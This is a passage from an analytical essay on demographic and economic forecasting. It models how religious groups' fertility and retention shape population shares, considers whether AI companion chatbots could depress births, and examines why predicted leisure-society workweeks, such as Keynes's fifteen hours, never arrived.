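The algebra shows why the 30 percent column stops falling. Let *g* be the religious group's growth factor (1.2), *r* the share of its children who stay (0.7) and *h* the secular growth factor (0.76). In each generation the religious group multiplies by *g* × *r*. If *q* is the number of secular people per religious person, then

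next *q* = (*h* ÷ *gr*) × *q* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

When *h* is smaller than *gr*, each generation shrinks the old *q* before adding a constant, so *q* settles down. When *h* is larger, *q* grows for ever. The religious share therefore has a floor only if growth times retention exceeds the secular growth rate, and the floor is

(*gr* − *h*) ÷ (*g* − *h*).

In the example, the share is (0.84 − 0.76) ÷ (1.2 − 0.76), or 18 percent. If 40 percent leave, *gr* is only 0.72 and the share falls towards zero.

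The floor is very sensitive to how many children leave. It is 45 percent if 20 percent leave, 18 percent if 30 percent leave, and under 5 percent if 35 percent leave, and it disappears if 37 percent leave. Yet after one generation, the religious share is 42.9 percent if 30 percent leave and 39.8 percent if 35 percent leave. Ordinary survey error could easily hide that difference.

A group's share of the population can have a floor even when no group is growing. In the example, the religious group shrinks by 16 percent a generation, and in the long run so does the whole population. For a group to grow in numbers, *gr* has to exceed 1. People who argue about whether "the religious will inherit the earth" often confuse the condition for a floor with the condition for growth, which is harder to meet, and a group can easily have a floor in its share while its numbers fall.

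### How strongly children resemble their parents

The model assumes that each group has a typical family size, which parents pass on to their children along with membership in the group. Three studies test or build on this assumption.

The economist Robert Rowthorn worked out a genetic version in 2011. In his models, a person's religion determines how many children they have, and genes affect how likely they are to leave the religion they grew up in or join another. According to Collins (2011), in *Heritability of religion and fertility*, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations if religious people have two or three times as many children as others. If they have 1.3 times as many, a gene that makes people more likely to be religious might need several hundred generations to spread from a low base to most of the population.

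In these models, people who leave the religious group take the gene with them, so it spreads through the secular population too. Even when half of the group's children left, the gene reached most of the population within 20 generations, although the group stayed much smaller than it would otherwise have been. So the models predict more people with a leaning towards religion, but not necessarily more religious people. Rowthorn speculated that in a secular society the leaning might show up instead as obedience to authority or conservatism.

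His forecasts for particular groups are bolder. Live Science's *Predisposition for Religion Can Spread Quickly* reports that very high-fertility groups such as ultra-Orthodox Jews would make up half of the wider population within ten generations. Varsity's *Evolving towards God?* reports his forecast that the Amish, a Christian group in North America that shuns much modern technology, would number 7 million by 2100 and 44 million by 2150. This forecast extends a trend, as Campbell's forecast of a billion Americans did, and it has the Amish population doubling every 19 years for well over a century.

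Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured how closely women's family sizes matched their mothers' in 40 developing countries. In recent cohorts, women with more siblings tend to have more children. In earlier cohorts the link was much weaker, and in many countries women with more siblings tended to have fewer children.

Vogl explains the break by education. Before birth rates fell, better-off parents had more children and also got more schooling for them. When birth rates began to fall, educated women were the ones who cut back, so daughters from large families were among the first to have small ones. This counts against treating high fertility as a fixed trait of a lineage, because the link between generations failed just when a forecaster would have needed it.

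Once small families are normal, the link returns and pushes average fertility up. Vogl's formula for the push is

β × (variance of mothers' family size ÷ average of mothers' family size),

where β is the number of extra children a woman has for each extra sibling. Suppose mothers averaged four children with a variance of four, and β is 0.1. Then the push is 0.1 of a child, or 4 percent if daughters average 2.5. Four percent is also what Vogl found on average in populations with fewer than three children per woman. Getting from 1.6 children to replacement would take about 30 percent, and the measured rates already include the 4.

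Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach a much stronger conclusion. In their model, parents decide how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their own identity. When the model is calibrated to American and world data, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows again. They argue that extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country. After ten generations in the model, Muslims are the world's largest religious tradition.

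The logic is sound, because a group that keeps *gr* above 1 for long enough eventually outweighs all the shrinking groups. The problem is the calibration. The two economists ran the model for the United States twice, and the population shrank when they divided people by race but grew when they divided the same population by religion.

Some of that difference is legitimate, since a model that divides people only by race can't capture the few religious communities that have six children per woman. But the two runs also measure fertility differently. The run by race uses the total fertility rate of 2023, after a long decline. The run by religion uses completed family size, which describes women who had their children over the previous few decades, when birth rates were higher. On that measure Latter-day Saints have 3.4 children and American Muslims 2.4, while in the run by race even Hispanic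 women have under 2. The run by religion also assumes bigger differences between groups in fertility and retention. Much of the reversal therefore comes from the inputs, and the paper is better evidence that the mix of groups will shift than that total population will recover.

Ten generations is also a long time to assume that rates stay constant. Ten generations ago, fertility in France had not yet begun to fall. Since then, devout families in Europe seem to have had more children than secular ones, yet Europe became secular.

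### Two groups that kept growing

Eric Kaufmann, a political scientist, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). He argued that once couples can choose their family size, the most religious choose much larger families, and that most children raised in strict groups stay in them. The religious share of the population should therefore rise in the long run. Two of his examples, the ultra-Orthodox Jews of Israel (Haredim) and the Amish, have grown about as he expected.

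*State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) counts 1.31 million Haredim, or 12.9 percent of Israel's population, using an algorithm that identifies them from government records. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counts 1.45 million, or 14.3 percent. It estimates growth at 4.2 percent a year, while Regev and Miletzky estimate 3.45 percent after allowing for people who leave the community. Over decades, that difference in growth would lead to very different population sizes.

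| Forecast | Haredi share of Israel's population | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bureau of Statistics, medium | 32% | 2065 |
| Israel Democracy Institute | 24.4% | 2050 |
| Regev and Miletzky, 6.2 births per woman | 23% | 2065 |
| Regev and Miletzky, 5 births per woman | 18% | 2065 |

All Israel News reported the institute's figure for 2050. The official forecast is the highest mainly because of its assumptions about births and about how many people leave the Haredi community. The Taub Center (2020), an Israeli policy institute, estimated that allowing for recent rates of leaving would, on its own, cut the ratio implied by the official projection for 2059 from 50 Haredim per 100 other Jews to about 35.

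Haredim leave their community at a low rate compared with members of most religions. Regev and Miletzky use a leaving rate of 13.5 percent, with 1.5 percent of other young Israelis joining. The Haredi growth factor is therefore about 6.2 ÷ 2.1 × 0.865, or 2.55 per generation, against 1.1 for other Jews, so the Haredim easily pass both tests in the model. If these rates stayed constant, they would become half of Israel's population in about 110 years.

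But the rates haven't been constant. Haredi women had 4.8 children on average in 1955 and 7.3 in 2003. The rise came as the community adopted a way of life in which men study religious texts full time. Haredi fertility has since fallen to 6.2, which Regev and Miletzky link to cuts in child allowances, the price of housing and women's entry into more demanding jobs. Arab women in Israel had 6.2 children in 1973, more than Haredi women at the time, and now have 2.6, so a forecaster in the mid-1970s who expected them to keep the higher rate would have been wrong.

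The three Haredi streams differ in how many people leave and how many children women have. The Israel Democracy Institute found that 5.4 percent of people from the Hasidic stream had left ultra-Orthodoxy, compared with 8.6 percent from the Lithuanian stream and 26.4 percent from the Sephardi stream. Hasidic women also have the most children (7.0), followed by Lithuanian women (6.6) and Sephardi women (5.3). If every stream kept these rates for a generation, the Sephardi share of the three would fall from about a third to a quarter, and average Haredi fertility would rise from about 6.3 to 6.4. The actual change within each stream has been far bigger, with average fertility dropping by more than one child in twenty years.

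The Amish are a much smaller group. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) puts their population at 411,060, and nearly all of its growth comes from births. Researchers at Penn State found that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 percent of people born Amish remain Amish, perhaps more in recent years. With these figures, the model has the population multiplying by about 2.5 each generation and doubling roughly every 20 years. Steve Nolt, who directs a research center on the Amish at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, gave the same doubling time to the radio station WYSU (2024).

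The growth is moving to new places. According to the Young Center's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026), the number of church districts rose by a third in nine years in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, the traditional heartland, and by nearly 60 percent in Kentucky and Missouri. Farmland in the heartland is scarce and expensive, and the Amish subgroups that farm least also have the fewest children and see the most of them leave the church. Nobody has established which causes which. *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) found that births in one large Ohio settlement vary with the attitudes of the people living nearby, so Amish family size responds to its surroundings.

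The persistence of the Amish is partly due to how the group is defined. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026* (2026) counts groups that travel by horse and buggy and excludes related churches whose members drive cars. A congregation that took up cars would drop out of the count, and the Amish would still look like people who never take up cars.

At their present growth rate, the Amish would reach 1 percent of Americans in about 60 years, after doubling in number about three times. By then, most of them could hardly be farmers.

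### The American cases that failed

Kaufmann also expected growth among larger American groups, including evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics and Latter-day Saints (Mormons), and in Quiverfull, a Protestant movement that rejects birth control. The forecast has gone badly for the large groups, where both fertility and the share of children who stay in the faith have fallen.

**Latter-day Saints.** Kaufmann quoted Rodney Stark's projection that the church would have 63 million members worldwide by 2080, which assumed growth of 30 percent a decade. By the church's figures, membership rose from 14.1 million in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020, or 18 percent. It recorded 121,000 new children in 2010 and 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic cut the number further. Latter-day Saint women who had finished having children by 2015 averaged 3.4 children, so the church needed to keep about 62 percent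 of its children to maintain its size. But birth rates in Utah, where the church is strongest, have since dropped below replacement. If younger members average 2.5 children, the church will need to keep 84 percent.

**Hispanic Catholics** had an annual fertility rate of 2.6 to 3 in the 1990s and 2000s, but the women ended up with an average of 2.2 to 2.6 children. Many immigrants have a baby soon after they arrive, so the annual rate overstated lifetime births for the same reason as in the baby boom. Young Hispanic Americans have also left Catholicism in large numbers.

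Tens of thousands of people belonged to the Quiverfull movement in 2010. Even if it had doubled every 18 years, it would still make up less than 1 percent of Americans in 2100. Its leading organization closed in 2013 after a scandal involving the founder.

**Evangelicals** are harder to summarize, because some of their churches are growing quickly. In the Institute for Family Studies' *America's Growing Religious-Secular Fertility Divide*, the demographer Lyman Stone compares the number of children each religious group has with the number he calculates it needs to maintain its size, given how many people join and leave.

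| American group | Children needed | Children per woman | Size after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative nondenominational churches | 0.8 | 1.9 | more than double |
| No religion | 0.8–0.9 | 1.3 | up 50–60% |
| Pentecostals | 1.8 | 2.1 | up about 15% |
| Conservative Protestant denominations | 2.4 | 1.8 | down 26% |
| Catholics and Orthodox | 3.1 | 1.9 | down 40% |
| Liberal Protestant denominations | 3.0 | 1.5–1.6 | down 48% |

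Members of conservative denominations and of conservative nondenominational churches have nearly the same number of children, but the denominations shrink by a quarter while the nondenominational churches more than double. The difference comes from switching, much of it from one kind of Protestant church to another. Switching also outweighed births in Pew's worldwide figures.

Stone estimates a net loss of 16 percent per generation for religious Americans as a whole. They need 2.44 children to make up for it and have 1.8 or 1.9, so their numbers fall by about a quarter each generation. Stone concludes that religious communities will shrink by more than half in three generations.

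Nonreligious women have only about 1.3 children, so their group would shrink even faster without people joining it. In the two-group model, if the 16 percent loss held steady, the religious share of the population would settle between 42 and 49 percent while both groups shrank. The 50 to 60 percent growth of the nonreligious can't last either, because it depends on drawing from a large religious population, and Stone acknowledges that a group gains less from conversion as it gets larger.

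There is no floor if the net loss exceeds about 30 percent. Stone's 16 percent is a 2014 figure for adults of all ages, and young Americans have been leaving faster than their grandparents did. The uncertainty in the net loss is about as large as the gap between 16 and 30 percent, so we can't be sure there is a floor.

### A plateau by mid-century?

Kaufmann has since defended a more modest claim. In an essay for the Institute for Family Studies, he says that secularization is the dominant trend in the United States and Catholic Europe, and that he already thought so in 2010. Projections he made with the demographers Vegard Skirbekk and Anne Goujon show the rise of the nonreligious leveling off by about 2050. Because believers have more children, he argues, secularism can hold its share of the population only if people keep leaving religion. The result depends on switching and migration in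 the short run and on births in the long run.

He gives several reasons why the climb should slow:

- Most immigrants come from religious countries, and they and their children stay religious longer than other residents do. In the 2000s the number of religious people in England and Wales fell by more than 2 million, but in London it rose by 440,000, as 1.6 million people from ethnic minorities settled in the city.
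- Americans who attend services regularly have about half a child more than those who never do. Stone's newer figures put the gap at 0.8.
- People who belonged out of habit are leaving, so those who remain are increasingly believers and harder to lose. In Scandinavia and France, Kaufmann says, nonreligion has leveled off at around half the population.

The last reason is the most important for the model because it means retention rises as a group shrinks, so even a group that starts below the threshold may climb above it. It also helps explain why American religious affiliation has hardly moved since 2019. But the share of Christians among the youngest adults is very low, which suggests further decline. Even if affiliation leveled off at half the population, with 5 percent attending weekly, there would be little regular religious practice.

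Immigration is the weakest support. It depends on policy, which can change after one election, and fertility in Latin America has fallen below replacement. If immigration causes the plateau, the plateau will be weak evidence of whether religious Americans persist.

Kaufmann's forecast was wrong for most American groups over the fifteen years that can be checked so far, and it is too early to test the plateau. The exceptions are groups that are hard to leave. A person who stops being Amish or Haredi may lose friends, family, a livelihood and a common language, whereas a Methodist can simply stop going to church. This suggests looking at how hard a group is to leave before looking at its birth rate.

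### AI companions, marriage and births

Some forecasts about AI depend on the same step. Many people expect AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, to lower marriage and birth rates. They argue that because a companion is always available and never demanding, some people will stop looking for a human partner, and fewer couples will mean fewer children.

Birth statistics can't yet show whether this is right, because even a large effect would hardly be visible in them. American fertility has been falling since 2007, and few people used chatbots of this kind before late 2022. An 18-year-old who started using a companion chatbot in 2023 won't turn 27 until 2032, and 27 is about the age at which American women now have their first child.

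Marriage rates could change sooner, but they were already falling before AI companions appeared, including in places with little exposure to such technology. Among Haredim aged 18 to 24, the married share fell from 46 percent in 2014 to about 35 percent in 2024. Regev and Miletzky attribute the fall mostly to money, since young women now need longer training before they can support a family. Comparing companion users with other people wouldn't show whether companions are responsible, because lonely and single people are more likely to try one. Better evidence would come from following the same people over several years, or from comparing countries that bar teenagers from companion apps with similar countries that don't.

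Suppose the forecast is right, and a fifth of young adults become so attached to companions that they have half as many children as they otherwise would. If everyone else has 1.6 children, the average falls by 10 percent, to 1.44. The users' children make up only 11 percent of the next generation. If children copied their parents exactly, heavy use would drop from 20 percent to 11 percent and then to 6 percent, and the average would rise most of the way back to 1.6 within two generations.

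Children probably won't copy their parents that closely, because they get their phones, apps and habits largely from friends and from companies that want them as customers. If 20 percent of each generation takes up companions, whatever their parents did, the lower birth rate is permanent, and nothing stops the share from rising. The long-run forecast therefore depends on how strongly avoiding companions runs in families, a quantity much like Vogl's β. Nobody can know it yet, because the first children of people who grew up with companions are mostly unborn. Small families are a discouraging precedent, because they spread from one family to another for two centuries, and the larger families of people who resisted them didn't reverse the trend.

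### Can a community refuse the technology?

The long-run effect would be smaller if some communities kept companions out and also kept their children. Haredi experience with the internet gives a rough idea of how hard that is. Many Haredi rabbis have campaigned against it and approve only filtered phones. Cahaner and Malach report these shares of Haredi adults using the internet:

| Years | Haredi adults online |
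|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 28% |
| 2012–13 | 43% |
| 2016–17 | 43% |
| 2018–19 | 54% |
| 2021–22 | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 69% |

For about five years resistance seemed to be holding, and anyone who looked at the numbers in 2017 could have concluded that internet use in the community had reached its limit. Use then rose by 25 percentage points in about five years, partly because of the pandemic, though it is still well below the 94 percent among other Israeli Jews. The community hasn't dissolved, and its fertility has been stable since 2020. A group can evidently accept a technology it once resisted and keep what holds it together, though the decline in births that began around 2004 makes it hard to tell how much the internet has harmed this one.

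A ban on AI companions might be easier to keep than a ban on the internet, because Haredi women need the internet for their jobs and nobody needs a companion chatbot for work. A community could allow AI for accounts and translation but forbid it as company, much as the Amish may ride in a car but not own one. But a general-purpose assistant can act as a companion whenever its user wants one, and a rule about the content of private conversations is hard to enforce.

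### When choices sort people faster than births

Even a perfectly persistent group takes a long time to matter. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and grows *d* faster per year than everyone else, it reaches half after

ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ *d* years.

A group that starts at 1 percent of the population and grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the rest needs ln(99) ÷ 0.025, or about 184 years, to reach half. Forecasts of AI's effects rarely look past 2050. By then, births would have raised such a group's share only from 1 percent to a little under 2 percent, so forecasters can safely ignore this growth.

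Choices can change a population much faster than births do. If a habit spreads from person to person, and the ratio of adopters to others doubles every two years, the habit goes from 1 percent of people to half in about 13 years. Internet use among Haredim rose by 25 percentage points in the time births took to raise the Haredi share of Israel's population by one or two points.

Schools, employers and governments can move people faster still, because they choose for many at once. The share of Haredi primary pupils in the state-supervised Haredi track rose from 0.6 percent in 2014 to 7.8 percent in 2026, and the number of pupils in the track rose by 70 percent in 2025 alone. Regev and Miletzky think that schools joined mainly for steadier funding and parents for lower fees and better job prospects, and that few had changed their beliefs. If a network of schools banned or required AI, tens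 of thousands of children would likewise stop or start using it in one autumn.

The mix of firms may change faster than the mix of people, since firms can grow or close within a few years. Suppose a quarter of an industry's output comes from firms that use AI heavily, and they grow 10 percentage points a year faster than their rivals. They will produce half of the output in about 11 years, even if no other firm starts using AI heavily. If they grow no faster than their rivals, heavy use will spread only as quickly as managers at other firms are persuaded to adopt it.

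Refusal could also spread by choice, and it would have to spread that way to matter before 2050. Parents who came to think that AI was harming their children might move to towns or schools without it, as Americans now move between churches. They would need such places to exist, and they would need jobs that don't depend on AI, because a refuser who works for an ordinary employer will be under pressure every day to use it.

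But sorting by choice is easy to undo. A family that joins a no-AI school this year can leave it next year, while a child who grows up speaking Pennsylvania Dutch on an Amish farm would give up much more by leaving. Births would start to matter only once communities that refuse AI had their own schools and jobs and married among themselves, making it hard to leave. An early sign would be whether the children still avoid AI companions after they leave home. If fewer than about two in three do at 30, even a group with three children per woman will shrink.

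## Assuming productivity would become free time: the leisure society

Output per hour of work rose through most of the twentieth century, and from 1930 to the early 1970s many economists, politicians and journalists expected this growth to bring people in rich countries a life of leisure. But people can take higher output per hour as more goods, more free time, or a mixture. The forecasters were mostly right about how fast output would grow, but people took much less of the gain as free time than they had forecast, and a large part of that time came in old age.

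### Fifteen hours a week, or thirty

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Depression set in. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. By then, people would have solved or nearly solved the economic problem, the struggle to get enough to live on. They would still want a little work to feel content, and Keynes suggested sharing out what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

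Later forecasters predicted closer dates. *May Day*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, collects several of their calculations. In 1954 Daniel Seligman of *Fortune* magazine calculated that American workers had taken about 60 percent of productivity gains since 1929 as income and 40 percent as leisure. If they kept doing so, and productivity grew by 2 or 3 percent a year, a 32-hour week would be widespread in about 25 years. Three years later the First National City Bank of New York used the split between income and leisure from 1909 to 1941 and arrived at 31 years.

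Vice President Richard Nixon promised a four-day week while campaigning in 1956. The Intercept (2023) quotes his claim that this was "simply projections of the gains we have made in the past four years", a very short period to project from. According to a *Washington Post* article reprinted in Jewish World Review, he also hoped to double everyone's standard of living in ten years, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year, more than three times what Americans usually manage per person. While still vice president, he backed away from the four-day week, saying it would reduce production, according to Naked Capitalism's *Why You Can’t Have a Shorter Workweek* (2017).

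The 1960s forecasts were bolder. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* repeated an estimate that only a tenth of Americans would be working by 2000. It also quoted John Fisher, of the think tank Tempo, who expected that by 1984 a man's life would be divided equally between education, work and retirement. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, probably the best-known work of futurology of its time. According to *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009), they put the working year at 2,000 hours and projected that it would fall to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000 if the postwar trend continued. They thought it more likely that people would start taking productivity gains as leisure again, which could bring the year "substantially below 1,500" hours.

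| Who and when | Forecast for a worker | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | 15 hours a week | 2030 |
| Seligman, 1954 | 32 hours a week | about 1979 |
| First National City Bank, 1957 | 32 hours a week | about 1988 |
| Sebastian de Grazia, as reported in 1967 | 31 hours a week, perhaps 21 | 2000 |
| Sebastian de Grazia, as reported in 1967 | 26 hours a week, perhaps 16 | 2020 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967, one scenario | 1,600 hours a year | 2000 |
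| Kahn and Wiener, 1967, "leisure" scenario | 1,100 hours a year | 2000 |

The de Grazia figures come from a 1967 North Carolina newspaper article that Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)* reproduces. They seem inconsistent with the 1962 book in which de Grazia, a political scientist, called the celebrated gains in free time since the 1850s "largely myth" and pointed out that earlier prophecies of leisure had all been wrong. The newspaper may have printed an illustration as a prediction.

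The typical forecast of the 1960s and 1970s was a full-time week of about 30 hours by 2000, according to *The 4-day work-week* (Veal, 2023). People now tend to remember the most extreme numbers instead. Some forecasters worried about the extra leisure. The physicist Dennis Gabor ranked the "Age of Leisure" with nuclear war and overpopulation as one of three great dangers, and Keynes expected a general "nervous breakdown" among people with nothing they had to do.

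### Where the 14-hour week came from

Many articles on this subject say that a Senate committee forecast, around 1965, a 14-hour work week by 2000. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman repeats the story in The Correspondent's *The solution to just about everything* and says the forecast also included at least seven weeks of holiday. The nearest match in the Senate's records is a June 1967 hearing, and the economist who testified there was not making a forecast.

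She was Juanita Kreps of Duke University, and the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Retirement and the Individual* (1967) prints her table. Kreps began with a standard projection in which output per person rose from $3,181 in 1965 to about $5,900 in 1985 if working time stayed the same. She then asked how much time Americans could free if they held output per person at its 1965 level and took all the growth as leisure. The answer for the working week was

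40 × 3,181 ÷ 5,902 ≈ 22 hours.

Alternatively, people could work 27 weeks a year, or retire at 38. Kreps said none of this was likely. In her milder example, a third of the growth became leisure. By 1980, that would give each worker an extra week of vacation and a workweek about two and a half hours shorter, and leave time to retrain 1 percent of the labor force every year.

Her extreme case then circulated without its condition. In *The Overworked American* (1991), the economist Juliet Schor wrote that experts had once estimated that Americans could by now have a 20-hour week, a six-month working year or retirement at 38. She took this from a magazine report of Senate testimony in 1967. Veal tried to find the testimony and could not, but Kreps's numbers closely match the reported figures.

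The origin of the 14-hour figure is harder to trace and remains unconfirmed. Kreps's table stops at 1985, but if her growth rate of about 3.1 percent a year continues to 2000, the same calculation gives 13.6 hours. Someone may have extended her table this way, though that is a guess. If the figure did start with Kreps, her projection became a forecast only because later writers left out the assumption behind it, which she had rejected.

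### What Keynes got right

Keynes made separate claims about wealth and working hours, and the one about wealth has held up very well. By 2014, output per person in the United States was six times its 1930 level, according to *Why 3-hour workdays haven't happened yet* (2014), already at the middle of the range he forecast for 2030. Britain's has grown more than fourfold. Keynes made this forecast when many people thought that progress was over.

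Keynes attached conditions to his forecast, including no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War followed within a decade, and the world's population has since quadrupled. But the wealth he predicted arrived anyway, so the broken conditions can't excuse his forecast about hours.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week by 2030 went well beyond the existing trend. A full-time American week had fallen from about 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. The same percentage fall over the next century would bring it to 32 hours, and the same fall in hours would bring it to 25. Keynes went much lower because he thought people would run out of things they wanted. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbors have, and relative ones, which we feel because satisfying them puts us above our neighbors. He expected the absolute needs to be met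 fairly soon. He conceded that the relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", but left them out of the forecast.

He also expected farming, mining and manufacturing to need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. Something like that happened, but it took longer than the "few years" he allowed. Those industries employed more than two-fifths of American workers in 1930 and employ about a tenth today. The people they no longer needed went to work in hospitals, schools, offices and restaurants.

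### Income and substitution effects

A worker whose hourly pay doubles from $20 to $40 has one reason to work less and another to work more. She can now earn her old income in half the time, so she can afford to work less, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off now costs her $40 in lost earnings instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

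A simple formula summarizes the outcome:

new hours = old hours × (new pay ÷ old pay)^(−*e*),

where *e* is roughly the percentage by which hours fall when pay rises by 1 percent. If the two effects cancel, *e* is zero. If people take the entire gain as time, *e* is 1. In the long record of rich countries, hours have fallen by something like 0.4 percent a year while productivity grew by about 2 percent, so *e* is about 0.2. Starting from the 47-hour week of 1930, different values give very different weeks:

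| *e* | Week after pay rises fourfold | Week after pay rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 hours | 38 hours |
| 0.2 | 36 hours | 31 hours |
| 0.55 | 22 hours | 15 hours |

So even if wealth grew to the top of Keynes's predicted range, his forecast required people to respond to it nearly three times as strongly as they have in the long run. An Econlib review of a book of essays on the forecast quotes a contributor who thought the two effects were in "more of a fair race" than Keynes assumed.

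The other forecasts can be put on the same scale. Seligman's 40 percent of productivity gains taken as leisure, for example, is an *e* of 0.4.

| Forecast or record | Implied *e* |
|---|---|
| Kreps, all growth taken as leisure (an illustration) | 1 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1,100-hour scenario | 0.65 |
| Keynes, eightfold pay | 0.55 |
| Seligman, 1954 | 0.4 |
| Kreps, milder example | 0.33 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1,600-hour scenario | 0.24 |
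| United States, 1830 to 1930 | about 0.25 |
| United States, 1950 to 2011 | about 0.1 |

Seligman's forecast is the clearest test because he stated both of his assumptions. The first was that productivity would grow by 2 or 3 percent a year, and from 1954 to 1979 it grew by 2.4 percent a year. The second was that 40 percent of the gains would go to leisure, which should have cut the work week by about 1 percent a year, from 40 hours to 31. The second assumption must have been wrong. He had based it on the years since 1929, which included the Depression, when employers and the government cut hours to spread scarce work, and the 1938 law that made 40 hours the standard. The economic historian Robert Whaples finds that the American work week fell sharply in the first third of the century and settled near 40 hours after the war (he is also the source for the leisure estimates below). The decline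 that Seligman extended had already stalled by 1954.

Kahn and Wiener saw that the decline in working hours had stalled, remarking that very little of the postwar productivity gain had gone into leisure. Their trend projection of 1,700 to 1,900 hours a year turned out about right for the average worker and too low for full-time workers. They would have done better here to keep to it, but they predicted that hours would start falling faster again and, as Veal notes, gave no reason to expect this.

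Veal suggests that slower productivity growth may explain why people did not gain the predicted leisure, but it accounts for less than half of the gap between the 1,100-hour scenario and the roughly 1,700 hours the average American worked in 2011. Kahn and Wiener's assumptions imply that output per hour would rise by about 150 percent by 2000, but it rose by about 85 percent. If people had responded to productivity growth as strongly as in the scenario, that smaller rise would still have cut the working year to about 1,340 hours.

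### Hours now, by the year and over a lifetime

Average annual hours per American worker, including part-timers, fell from 1,909 in 1950 to 1,704 in 2011. But full-time workweeks stayed between about 42 and 44 hours from 1970 to 2000, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shortage of Leisure*.

Europeans cut their hours more. The Los Angeles Times' *The 8 hour work day was the paramount goal of unions* (2024) reports Schor's testimony to the Senate that Americans work 400 hours a year more than Germans and 200 more than French, Dutch and British workers. Subtracting those gaps from the American figure gives a rough comparison:

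| | Hours a year | Averaged over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,700 | 33 |
| France, Netherlands, Britain | about 1,500 | 29 |
| Germany | about 1,300 | 25 |
| Keynes's forecast | 780 | 15 |

A 30-hour week with five weeks of holiday comes to about 1,400 hours a year. The average German therefore already works less than the typical forecaster of the 1960s predicted, although part-time jobs lower that average considerably. Full-time employees in Germany still work far more than 30 hours in a normal week.

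Working lives have changed more than working weeks. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* gives estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts for men aged 20. Work took up 49 percent of the time available to them over the rest of their lives in 1881, 33 percent in 1951 and 20 percent in 2011. Longer retirement explains much of the fall after 1951. Kreps foresaw this shift, telling the Senate that a man born in 1960 could expect to spend 25 years of his life outside the labor force, compared with 16 for a man born in 1900, with the extra years split between school and retirement. But the man born in 1960 would also live so much longer that he would work nearly 7,000 more hours in total.

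Fisher's forecast that life would divide into three equal parts went too far, since most people still work for about half of their lives. But Fisher was right about the direction of change, which weekly working hours alone don't show.

Paid hours also leave out work at home. In 1930 a typical couple lived on one full-time job, and the wife did the cooking, washing and cleaning without pay. If both spouses now work 40 hours a week, the household does far more paid work than in 1930, even though each job is shorter. *Shortage of Leisure* cites a White House estimate that American parents had 22 fewer hours a week at home in 1999 than in 1969, mostly because women had taken jobs.

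Researchers measure leisure with time diaries, in which people write down what they did through a whole day. American diaries show that men and women both gained several hours of leisure a week between the 1960s and the early 2000s, men by doing less paid work and women by doing less housework. For a longer period, Whaples reports Robert Fogel's estimate that a male head of household had 1.8 hours of leisure a day in 1880 and more than three times as much by 1995.

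Diaries are also a useful check on complaints about overwork. People who say they work 75 hours a week or more overstate their hours by about 25, according to research cited in Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014).

### Why the week stopped shrinking

Around 1970, French and German workers averaged about as many hours as American workers. The countries had much the same technology and all grew richer, but their working hours later diverged. A good explanation of why the predicted leisure society did not arrive should account for this divergence.

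Differences in income can't explain why Germans work 23 percent fewer hours than Americans. If a 1 percent rise in income reduces hours by about 0.2 percent (an *e* of 0.2), German workers would need to earn nearly four times as much as Americans to choose hours that short, and they earn no more. Something else must explain the gap, and most of the popular explanations account for it poorly.

**New wants.** Business leaders of the 1920s set out to teach people to want more things. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt calls this the "new economic gospel of consumption", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Elusive Search For 'Golden Age of Leisure'*. Keynes underestimated how much people would come to want. In 1930 nobody was budgeting for air travel, antibiotics or smartphones. New wants help to explain why the 15-hour week never arrived, but they do little to explain the 400-hour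 gap, because Germans buy cars and phones too.

**Unequal gains.** Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Workers whose pay does not rise have no gains to trade for shorter hours. Inequality did rise more in America than in Germany, which fits this explanation. But the American week settled near 40 hours just after the war and stayed there through the 1950s and 1960s, when pay was rising quickly at every level. The people who gained most afterwards did not take more time off either. The *Fortune* article reports that highly educated American men had 1.2 hours less leisure a week in 2007 than in 1985, which is what a strong substitution effect would produce.

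Employers pay some fixed costs for each worker regardless of hours, including recruitment, training and, in the United States, usually health insurance. Suppose these come to $200 a week and pay is $30 an hour. A 40-hour worker then costs $35 an hour, and a 20-hour worker costs $40. Employers will therefore offer long weeks and resist short ones, even for workers who would accept less pay for more free time. This pressure is weaker where the state provides health care, which is consistent with the gap in working hours between the United States and those countries, but the size of the effect is hard to establish.

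**Status competition.** Keynes's relative needs work like an arms race. A lawyer who goes home at three falls behind her colleagues in income and promotion, but a law that sent every lawyer home at three would leave their ranking unchanged. People in this position would work longer hours when each decides alone than they would choose as a group. If this explanation is right, hours should fall most where people can set them jointly.

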